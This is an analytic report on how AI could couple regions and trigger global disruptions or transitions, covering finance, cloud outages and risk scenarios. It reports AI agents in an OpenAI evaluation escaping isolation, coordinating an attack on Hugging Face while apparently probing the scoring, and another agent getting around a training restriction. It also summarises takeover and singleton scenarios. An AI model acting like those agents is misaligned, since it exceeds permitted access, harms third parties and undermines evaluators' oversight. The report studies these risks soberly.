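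Power supply still links regions slowly, through fuel and construction. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy, so a long interruption of gas shipments could affect chip supplies on every continent. New transmission lines often take many years to build. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that "constraints on energy could impair the AI-led impetus" in the world economy, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026).

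### When many users share one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same algorithm and can therefore fail together, just as a field planted with a single variety of wheat can lose its whole crop to one disease. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost nine-tenths of what American firms spent on access to language models.

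Monoculture does not necessarily increase average harm. Suppose 100 banks use AI to check payments, and any model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that blocks valid payments.

| Arrangement | Average number of banks affected a year | Chance that at least half are affected in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| All use one model | 1 | 1% |
| Five models, each used by 20 banks | 1 | 0.001% |
| Every bank has its own model | 1 | Practically zero |

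If 100 banks all use one AI model that has a 1% chance of failing each year, every bank's payments stop in about one year out of 100. If each bank uses a different model with the same chance of failing, one bank has trouble in a typical year, and its customers can use another bank. But if all those models run in one cloud that itself has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of a widespread failure returns to about 1% a year.

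*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes failures of a single widely used model from failures of several models at once. Several models can fail together if their developers used similar data or designs, and experiments on correlated errors support this possibility. Buying from a second developer therefore protects a firm well against an outage but less well against a mistake that both developers' models make.

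A flaw in a shared model can affect many users at once, even if they use it for different tasks. Hacker and colleagues describe a biased language model that distorts hiring, lending and online content moderation at the same time. The ECB similarly concluded that banks and asset managers can face a shared risk even if one uses a provider's AI to detect fraud and another to choose investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

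European law gives more weight to a model's power than to how many organisations rely on it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss a small model built into critical infrastructure and catch a large one that few people use. Their objection seems right for measuring coupling, because a fault spreads to a model's users however much computing power the training took.

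How faults spread and get fixed also depends on who runs the model. When the developer runs it, a faulty update can reach every customer within minutes, but so can the repair. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, users can keep an old version if an update goes wrong, but the developer cannot fix dangerous flaws in copies that other people hold.

Variety does not guarantee stability either. Darius and colleagues include a scenario in which different kinds of AI agents interact and make an electricity market chaotic. Switching suppliers also takes longer than a code change if a firm has to retest every task the old model did.

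Control over a model is more likely to cause lasting change than a fault in it. Seers (2026), *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*, reports that the US administration's controlled release of Anthropic's Mythos model at one point restricted it to US nationals. Such a rule can divide countries with access from those without it for as long as it stays in force, even if nothing malfunctions.

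### Shares and debts tied to AI

Financial markets connect people to AI companies whether or not they use AI. Seven American technology companies made up 33% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in October 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). If those seven lost 40% of their value and other share prices stayed the same, the index would fall by about 13%. Pension funds in many countries own these shares, so low earnings at a data centre in Texas could reduce the savings of a teacher in Denmark.

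AI companies have also begun to borrow heavily. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centre networks, account for 10% of worldwide issuance of investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to IMF figures in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Investment-grade bonds are loans to borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate of around 8% of corporate investment-grade issuance in 2026, or more than $305 billion. The two estimates may count different bonds, but both show that lenders are now much more exposed to these companies.

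Hyperscalers borrow from investors in many countries. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that they sold bonds in nine currencies that year. Their debts and other commitments, such as long leases on data centres, came to more than $4 trillion.

Some AI investors are funding their own customers. In Realtid's *IMF*, the IMF counted 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, mostly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the companies promised to buy $1.4 trillion of chips and services from the investors. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to buy $40 billion of computing from it, and the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a major customer. Its lenders may then become nervous.

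When investors borrow, a moderate fall in prices can turn into a much larger one. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million to buy $300 million of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $240 million, of which only $40 million belongs to the fund. To get back to borrowing twice its own money, the fund has to sell $120 million of shares, half of what it has left. Those sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

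The forced sales can spread to assets unconnected with AI, because a fund that needs cash sells whatever it can. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports a Bank of England warning that heavy losses on shares could make investors sell government bonds too. Governments in countries with no AI industry would then pay more to borrow. AI companies' demand for loans may already be raising interest rates worldwide, though much more slowly than forced sales would.

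The effects of a crash would depend on its cause. If AI proved less useful than investors had hoped, companies would build fewer data centres, and AI would drive less change in many countries. But the IMF also saw growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected. The ECB warned that cheaper models could reduce the value of AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Share prices could then collapse because AI had become cheap, which would also encourage firms everywhere to adopt it. The financial disruption might pass within two or three years while the change in how people work continued.

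### What central banks and global watchdogs expect

Official bodies have become more worried as the debts have grown. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system for the G20 group of large economies, listed dependence on a few providers and similar behaviour among market participants as two of the main risks from AI. Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence* also reports the FSB's view that existing rules already covered many of these risks.

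In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because companies were paying for the boom mostly without borrowing. In April 2026 the IMF's stability report still judged that a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October 2026 the IMF was warning that an AI correction could have global consequences. Debt had grown over that year, so much of the reason for the earlier calm no longer held.

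Vedomosti's *Экономисты ЕЦБ предупредили о рисках для финансовых рынков из-за ИИ* (2026) reports a further ECB argument that several different forces used to move markets, which let investors spread their risks, but the expectation that AI will be very profitable now supports shares, bonds and private loans alike. Shares in a chip maker, a bond from a cloud company and a stake in a power supplier would all lose value if that expectation proved wrong, even though they look like three different investments.

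None of these bodies forecasts that the whole system will fail. The IMF said that an AI sell-off, a jump in government borrowing costs or a large cyberattack would not necessarily threaten financial stability by itself, but could if weaknesses elsewhere amplified it. In its tests of a hypothetical downturn, reported in MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, most banks had enough capital, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with weak capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) noted that banks might have little direct exposure to AI but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders.

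LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that a sharp fall in share prices, led by AI companies, could reduce British output by as much as 2.2 percentage points. That would be a painful recession, but most people would keep their jobs and most institutions would work as before.

So far, shocks have spread through these links less than the warnings might suggest. Major share indices fell by about 4–6% in the three months before late November 2026, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers to other markets were limited. This is evidence against very tight coupling, but only for moderate shocks. Network theory gives good reason to expect that banks that easily absorb a moderate loss may still spread a large one.

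The agreement among these institutions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they study the same markets and talk to one another. Their job is to look for dangers, and issuing a warning hurts them less than missing a crisis. They give no probability for a global crash, and because they focus on financial stability, they do not estimate the chance of a lasting change in how most people live.

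AI agents could make these links faster. *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (TechCentral, 2026) describes a survey, cited by the FSB, in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were using agents, although more than half of those were only running trials. The FSB suggested that a person should approve transactions above a certain size. That would slow a chain of automatic sales if the approvers had time to think and did not simply approve everything.

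### Substitutes and separate supply chains

Open-weight models are the quickest substitute for a model that a developer withdraws. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, so a firm that switched from a leading model to an open-weight one would lose about three months of progress in capability. It would still need computing capacity to run the new model, which it might not have after a chip shortage or a cloud failure.

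China is building an alternative at almost every level. It has its own cloud companies, model developers and, in Huawei, a designer of AI chips. Its chip makers have never had access to ASML's most advanced machines, so they use older ones, which makes chips with the smallest features slower and more expensive to produce. These alternatives would still reduce the harm to China from a failure at TSMC or Nvidia.

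American export controls on advanced chips have widened this separation since October 2022. In the short run, the controls show how strong the dependence is, because a ban only hurts a buyer who cannot get the product elsewhere. Over several years, they weaken that dependence by giving Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. The separation remains incomplete because China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers in every bloc need, and researchers in both countries read one another's papers.

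National AI programmes usually remove less foreign dependence than their names imply. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 AI chips. Korean data centres and models would keep working if an American cloud failed, and a foreign government could not switch them off as easily. But South Korea would still need Nvidia for the next generation of chips, so such a programme protects a country better against fast interruptions than against slow ones.

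The cost of spare capacity limits all these substitutes. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to conclude that financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. A large bank can afford a second provider, but a small hospital may not be able to. Likewise, the poorest countries are likely to have the fewest alternatives, even though they use AI least.

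### One world or a few large blocs

Fragmentation lowers the chance that one failure or one decision will affect everyone. It does much less to reduce the risk from a common driver, because rival blocs can develop similar AI at similar times without sharing suppliers. It may also increase the number of places where an abrupt change could begin.

Suppose a tightly linked world has a 10% chance of an abrupt shift over some period. If it splits into two separate blocs, each with its own 10% chance, a shift somewhere becomes almost twice as likely, but both blocs rarely shift. Suppose also that the blocs are rivals, and a shift in one has a 50% chance of frightening the other into following. Exactly one bloc would have shifted by itself in 18% of cases, and in half of those both now shift.

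| Arrangement | Chance that at least one bloc shifts | Chance that the whole world shifts |
|---|---|---|
| One tightly linked world | 10% | 10% |
| Two separate blocs | 19% | 1% |
| Two rival blocs | 19% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that rivalry can cancel the protection that separation provides. Each government would only need to watch the other and fear falling behind, even if the blocs traded no chips and shared no cloud.

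Real blocs would also have unclear borders. Many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America buy both Chinese equipment and American software, and some may keep doing so on purpose. If one bloc cut them off, they could switch to the other, but a shift in either would affect them.

The two blocs would probably change in different ways. One might rely on a few private companies while the other put AI under close state control, and each could keep its new arrangements long after the rivalry had eased. If both changed within a couple of years, most of the world would have gone through an abrupt and lasting transition, but to two different systems.

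## Events that struck many regions at once

Several shocks have already spread around the world through shared suppliers and markets, some within minutes and others over months. To compare them, it helps to ask what set each one off, what the affected places had in common, how many places it hit and how fast, how long recovery took, and what stayed changed. Only the answer to the last question distinguishes a transition from a disruption, and there is usually the least evidence for it.

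### Synchronous failure and the crises of 2008

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, argue that global crises increasingly develop in two stages. First, slow stresses build up inside separate systems, such as banking and oil supply, until they exceed what each system can cope with. The systems then fail at about the same time, worsen each other's failures, and spread the damage through the networks that connect countries. The paper defines a crisis as a sudden event that quickly harms many people but need not last, so it can be either a disruption or a transition.

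A system can become overloaded under the same stress as before if its reserves shrink. Suppose a country stores enough grain for 60 days, and a failed harvest would use up 40 days' worth. If the government sells half the store to save money, the same failure would leave the country ten days short. Many countries had reduced their grain stores before 2008 because they trusted world markets to supply them.

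Stresses also combine in different ways. A malaria outbreak needs both the parasite and mosquitoes, so removing either one prevents it. But if either of two stresses could cause a crisis alone, a government has to relieve both to prevent it.

In this account, oil and finance became fragile separately. Demand for oil kept growing while older fields declined, which left little spare supply. Banks had packaged risky mortgages into investments that few buyers could value. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to almost $150 in June, and American petrol passed $4 a gallon. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that these higher prices caused households with long commutes and little money to spare to default on their mortgages. The investments built on those mortgages lost value, the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, and banks stopped dealing with partners whose losses they could not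 judge. World trade collapsed, and by the end of the year oil cost less than $50 a barrel.

It is well established that the crisis spread through the banks, but petrol's role is less certain, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about the trigger. US house prices had been falling since 2006, and the investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008, before petrol reached $4. They cite evidence from five metropolitan areas that house prices in 2007 fell most, and foreclosures were most common, far from city centres. But distant suburbs also had many of the newest houses and riskiest loans. Expensive petrol probably made the crisis worse rather than starting it.

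They also write that every major economic region began to contract at the same time. This can be true only of the first months, because Kose and colleagues found that emerging and developing economies as a group kept growing in 2009.

Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Demand was rising, good new farmland was scarce, and expensive oil raised farmers' costs while encouraging them to grow crops for fuel. Grain stocks were low, so shocks such as a long drought in Australia had a large effect on prices. Brazil, India and Vietnam then banned some food exports to protect their own consumers, which together raised prices for everyone else. Riots and violence broke out in dozens of poor countries.

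Farmers responded quickly, and the main wheat and maize exporters produced 25–30% more the following year. Yet prices generally stayed higher than in the 1990s, and by spring 2011 they averaged 20% above their 2008 level. This is weak evidence of a transition, because rising demand and expensive energy were still pushing prices up. To show hysteresis, prices would have to stay high after those pressures eased.

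The financial crisis had clearer lasting effects. World output was growing again by 2010, but US unemployment did not return to its December 2007 rate of 5% until late 2015. International rules raised the best-quality capital that banks must hold from 2% to 7% of their risk-adjusted assets, and remained in force after the panic ended. Even so, Homer-Dixon and colleagues judged in 2015 that financial market regulation was still generally weak.

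### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. It released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other organisations that run critical services.

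According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. The flaw had been in the software since February. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st item, so their success was no evidence that the next update would be safe.

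Only computers that were online during those 78 minutes could receive the update. It was mid-afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so American office computers that were off for the night did not receive it.

China also escaped most of the trouble, because few organisations there use CrowdStrike. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* reports that the problems in China were mainly at foreign firms, such as international hotel chains. Most of CrowdStrike's customers were in Europe and the United States, according to an analyst quoted by NBC Los Angeles. The damage was concentrated where CrowdStrike had customers, which suggests that the cause was a shared dependency. If the failure had spread mainly through trade, China would have been hit harder, because it trades heavily with the countries that suffered.

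Repair was slow because technicians often had to reach each computer in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet monitoring that was already in place to detect cyberattacks on American hospitals, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. About 58% of the hospital services whose recovery was timed were back within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than two days. If 58% of the remaining services had recovered in every six-hour period, only about 0.1% would have been out that long, so a typical recovery time can be a poor guide to how long the slowest services take.

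These figures are approximate. Tully and colleagues could not observe what happened inside the hospitals, and a separate fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud overlapped with the CrowdStrike outage, so some disruptions may have had another cause. About 22% of the affected services dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either unrelated to patient care or had a purpose the researchers could not identify.

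By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was about 99% of what it had been before. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

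### Cloud outages in late 2025

On the night of 19–20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were updating the same internet address records. One replaced a new set of records with an old set, which the other then deleted. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that this left a widely used database in Northern Virginia without an address, so nothing could connect to it.

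The database was available again within three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's servers lost track of many of them. It then tried to register them all again at once, and each attempt took so long that it expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system before the queue cleared. The outage showed hysteresis, since its effects continued for hours after the original fault was fixed.

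Because of the delays, new servers started before their network connections were ready. Automatic checks then wrongly flagged healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which reduced capacity just when customers needed it. Engineers ended that part of the disruption by switching off the automatic removal.

Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers outside Virginia could not sign in, and one AWS data service rejected certain users in every region because it looked up their details in Virginia.

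Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received 11 million reports, 3 million of them from the US, according to CBS News. The reports concerned more than 2,500 companies (Salina Post, 2025). These are counts of complaints, so they show that the outage was international but not how many people it affected.

Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, service also failed at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that helps an AI model distinguish human visitors from automated ones. A change to a database had doubled the size of this file, which made it too large for the software that read it.

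Cloudflare sends the file to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new attacks, and the faulty version spread just as quickly. At first the network alternated between receiving good and bad versions, so it kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began, and everything worked normally after just under six.

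On 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished correcting the weaknesses behind the earlier outage, another failure lasted about 25 minutes and hit 28% of the applications that use its network, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). The repairs that would have prevented both outages took more than half a year, far longer than restoring service.

### Share prices and fears about AI

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. The usual explanation is that DeepSeek's R1 model led investors to think companies could build good AI with fewer chips. Shares in the machine maker ASML fell by about 7%, and those in Siemens Energy, a German supplier of power equipment, by about 20%.

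The timing does not fully fit this explanation. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and its claim to have trained a previous model for under $6 million was a month old. Public attention had grown since then, as DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart.

The pattern of gains and losses is stronger evidence. Shares in chip makers and power suppliers fell sharply, while those of Apple, which was spending much less on AI than its rivals, rose by about 3%. A general scare, for example about interest rates, would probably have hurt Apple's shares too. DeepSeek therefore very likely caused the fall, although investors took days to react.

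The fall was international but narrow. The S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% that day, although more of its companies rose than fell. Nvidia made up roughly 6.7% of the index, so its fall accounted for about 1.1 of those 1.5 percentage points.

Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day but did not close above their earlier price until June. US tariffs shook the whole market in the meantime, so it is hard to say how long recovery from the DeepSeek shock itself took. The largest cloud companies kept increasing their spending on data centres.

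In February 2026 investors worried that AI would replace existing products and workers. After Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell about 16% on 3 February. India's index of IT companies fell almost 6% the next day. Shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers and freight companies had similar falls over the following ten days.

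That sequence more likely came from investors applying the same idea to one industry after another than from a cascade, because insurance brokers and freight companies have little effect on each other's profits.

AI explains some of these falls better than others. The link is fairly clear for Thomson Reuters, because the new tools competed with part of its business. On 12 February the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell by about 15% after a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines promoted its AI for freight. The news probably triggered the fall, but its size suggests that investors were already nervous. On 23 February, when the main US indices fell by more than 1%, many investors were discussing a hypothetical scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment. They were also reacting to new US tariffs, and the fall does not show how much each contributed.

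Even when fear of AI clearly caused share prices to fall, the fall does not show that AI had replaced anyone. Suppose a software company is worth $100 million, and investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that AI will soon make it worthless. Its value drops to $80 million in a day, although no customer has left. If the fear proves groundless, the value can recover just as quickly. A long slump could still do lasting damage, because a low share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff.

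### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack struck one organisation, so it provides little evidence of how closely regions are linked. It does show how many agents can act together and how quickly institutions respond.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. An evaluation at one company can therefore produce coordinated action that would otherwise need hundreds of people.

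Containment came late. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

The wider response took longer still. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A US senator opened an inquiry in September. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction during training, as the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI announced a broader pause. This second incident suggests that the first response had not solved containment. It is too early to tell whether these pauses will lead to lasting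 rules.

### How the cases compare

| Event | What set it off | What the affected shared | Reach and speed | Recovery | What stayed changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008–9 | Mortgage losses, perhaps worsened by expensive petrol | Banks, credit and trade | Most rich economies within months | About a year for world output, almost eight for US unemployment | Stricter bank rules |
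| Food crisis, 2006–8 | Drought, expensive oil and low stocks, then export bans | Grain and energy markets | Dozens of poor countries over about two years | About a year for harvests | Higher and less stable prices |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | One security program | 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | Hours for most hospital services, ten days for 99% of the software | Staged updates |
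| AWS, October 2025 | Conflict between two automated programs | One cloud region | More than 2,500 companies within a day | About 14.5 hours | New safeguards |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file | One network | Customers worldwide within minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for everything | Safer configuration changes |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Sudden attention to a cheaper model | Expectations about demand for chips | Chip and power shares in several countries in a day | Days to months | Little, as data-centre spending kept rising |
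| Sell-offs, February 2026 | Fear of AI, mixed with other news | Expectations about which work AI would replace | Several industries within weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents in an evaluation | One developer's systems | One organisation, about 700 agents, three days | Weeks of delayed training | Too early to tell |

The technical cases show that a disturbance can reach many countries before anyone understands it. These disturbances spread quickly because the same software or data went everywhere at once. Food prices, which depended on harvests and export decisions, took about two years to peak.

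The technical failures ended quickly because people could still go back to what had worked before. Cloudflare restored an earlier version of its file, and hospitals could fall back on manual procedures, although Tully and colleagues warn that hospitals are often poorly prepared for those procedures, which also make medical errors more likely. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI five years ago would no longer have those staff to fall back on. The quick recoveries are therefore good evidence that suppliers' faults tend to pass, but they don't show that the world could easily reverse its adoption of AI or that it is far from a global transition.

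Hospitals resumed using computers after the CrowdStrike outage rather than reverting to paper. Their earlier move to electronic records was a lasting change, but it took many years and did not appear in any list of sudden global events. The outage disrupted the new system, and the quick recovery shows how firmly hospitals had adopted it.

The length of a disruption also affects whether it leaves lasting change. A shop with enough cash for a month can survive a 14-hour cloud outage but may close for good after a year of weak sales. Of these cases, the financial crisis affected people's working lives longest and left some of the clearest institutional changes. If AI caused a lasting transition through a crisis, that crisis would more likely resemble the one in 2008 than the CrowdStrike outage.

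### Shocks that stayed local

Most of these events are well known because they spread, so they cannot show how often shocks spread. If suppliers made 10,000 faulty changes a year and three caused trouble worldwide, someone who studied only those three would conclude that faults always spread, although 99.97% did not.

The choice of cases also distorts the evidence on recovery. Outages have a clear beginning and end, and service providers publish detailed reports on them once service is back. A gradual loss of skills has no clear dates, and no one publishes a comparable report when it happens. A collection of sudden events will therefore contain many disruptions and few slow transitions, regardless of how common each actually is.

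Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose their two cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it. They suggest that researchers could list all the crises of the past century that meet their definition and check whether the pattern is becoming more common. That would be a fairer test, but their definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. To estimate how often shocks spread, researchers would also need records of contained shocks, but companies have little reason to publish records of bad updates caught early in staged releases or bank losses that other banks absorbed.

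## Scenarios and expert forecasts

No past event shows what AI far more capable than today's would do to the world, so researchers use scenarios of how a change could happen and surveys of when experts expect it. Most of the scenarios concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A global transition could also be good for people, but these scenarios are still relevant because they have to explain what starts a worldwide change, how it spreads and why nobody reverses it.

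In the AI risk literature, a catastrophe can be smaller than a global transition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's people across a wide area but allows eventual recovery.

### A decisive event or an accumulation of harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system, far more capable than people, causes an abrupt disaster. The standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. To do so, it takes over computers, factories and power supplies, and it removes people who might switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and the AI can take control of anything important.

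In the accumulative version, many less powerful AI systems each do limited damage. The problems start locally, but they spread along particular links and make one another worse. For example, people who have seen too many fake videos may ignore genuine instructions during a cyberattack. Institutions gradually lose their ability to repair the damage, until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived.

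Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and American and Chinese blocs run separate technological and financial systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The story does not fit the argument very well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a fragile world, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even in a resilient one. The story therefore can't show that the earlier accumulation made the difference. The separation between the blocs should also make it harder for a technical or financial failure to spread between them, although a war could still involve both.

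She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can reach almost every country within months, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies reopened and world output recovered.

Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor warning signs and simulate how the harms combine. But she does not specify where the critical thresholds are. If they are unknown, a long period without collapse could mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the world has not yet reached a threshold.

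### Whether repair keeps up with damage

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, but their resistance leads to more surveillance. In practice, voters, courts and unions sometimes reverse harm.

Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and people repair a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If the institutions collapse at 60, they survive however long the harm continues. But if AI then weakens the repair rate to a tenth, the damage rises towards 100 and passes 60 in the third year.

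The accumulative hypothesis depends heavily on whether AI weakens a society's ability to repair itself. Countries that repair themselves at different rates would collapse at different times, and some would never collapse. A worldwide collapse would happen only if this ability weakened in most countries at about the same time, or if the first collapses caused the others.

Gradual loss of control would have many slow causes but could still end in a single, abrupt collapse, so whether it is a single event depends on whether one counts the causes or the collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, but the paper's definition also ends with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe.

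### One actor in control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more direct route to worldwide change, through what he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

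Bostrom later argued that AI could give one project enough of a lead to take control of the world. In his account, the speed of improvement depends on the ratio of the effort going into AI to the difficulty of improving it. He expects effort to rise sharply once AI does most of the work itself, and difficulty to fall. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* reports his conclusion that the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it would probably take months or years, or happen even faster, though it could take decades or longer.

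The summary's writer calls this one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book and doubts that it holds. The premise that difficulty will fall is the argument's weakest, because the estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite for software research show it rising.

The speed of a takeoff determines how much a small lead matters. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a three-month takeoff before the rival had begun. In a five-year takeoff, the rival would begin when the leader was only a tenth of the way through.

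Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one actor could gain such an advantage even if progress were gradual. Critics of Bostrom expect many projects to advance together and to form coalitions against any leader. Kokotajlo replies with analogies from history, though he calls this at best one argument among many. The possibility is worth taking seriously partly because, as in the growth models, the same delay leaves followers further behind when progress is faster.

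Better technology does not automatically give a country control of others. A rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten terrible damage, so the leading country would need a way to disarm it, deter it or persuade it to give in. Rivals that expected this might also act before the leading country was ready.

If one actor did gain control, it could impose changes on countries that had never adopted AI. This scenario therefore requires less similarity between regions than any of the others. The result would be a single global transition, and it would probably last because the actor could suppress challenges. Daily life might still change little. For example, a singleton that banned rival AI projects and did little else would cause a global institutional transition without an economic one.

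### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI trying to seize power. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, and customers with money to spend. In the US, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

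If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments would have less reason to treat people well. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but with less money and influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Automated police and armies would also remove a limit on governments, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

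People might lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose they receive 60 of 100 units of output. If output then grows to 10,000 units and people receive 120, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. In the more extreme version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve the economic problem but create a political one. People would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. They add that companies could use money from AI to buy political influence and weaken the rules that limit them.

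Competition links the regions in this scenario. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its army may fear its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least control. They conclude that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent".

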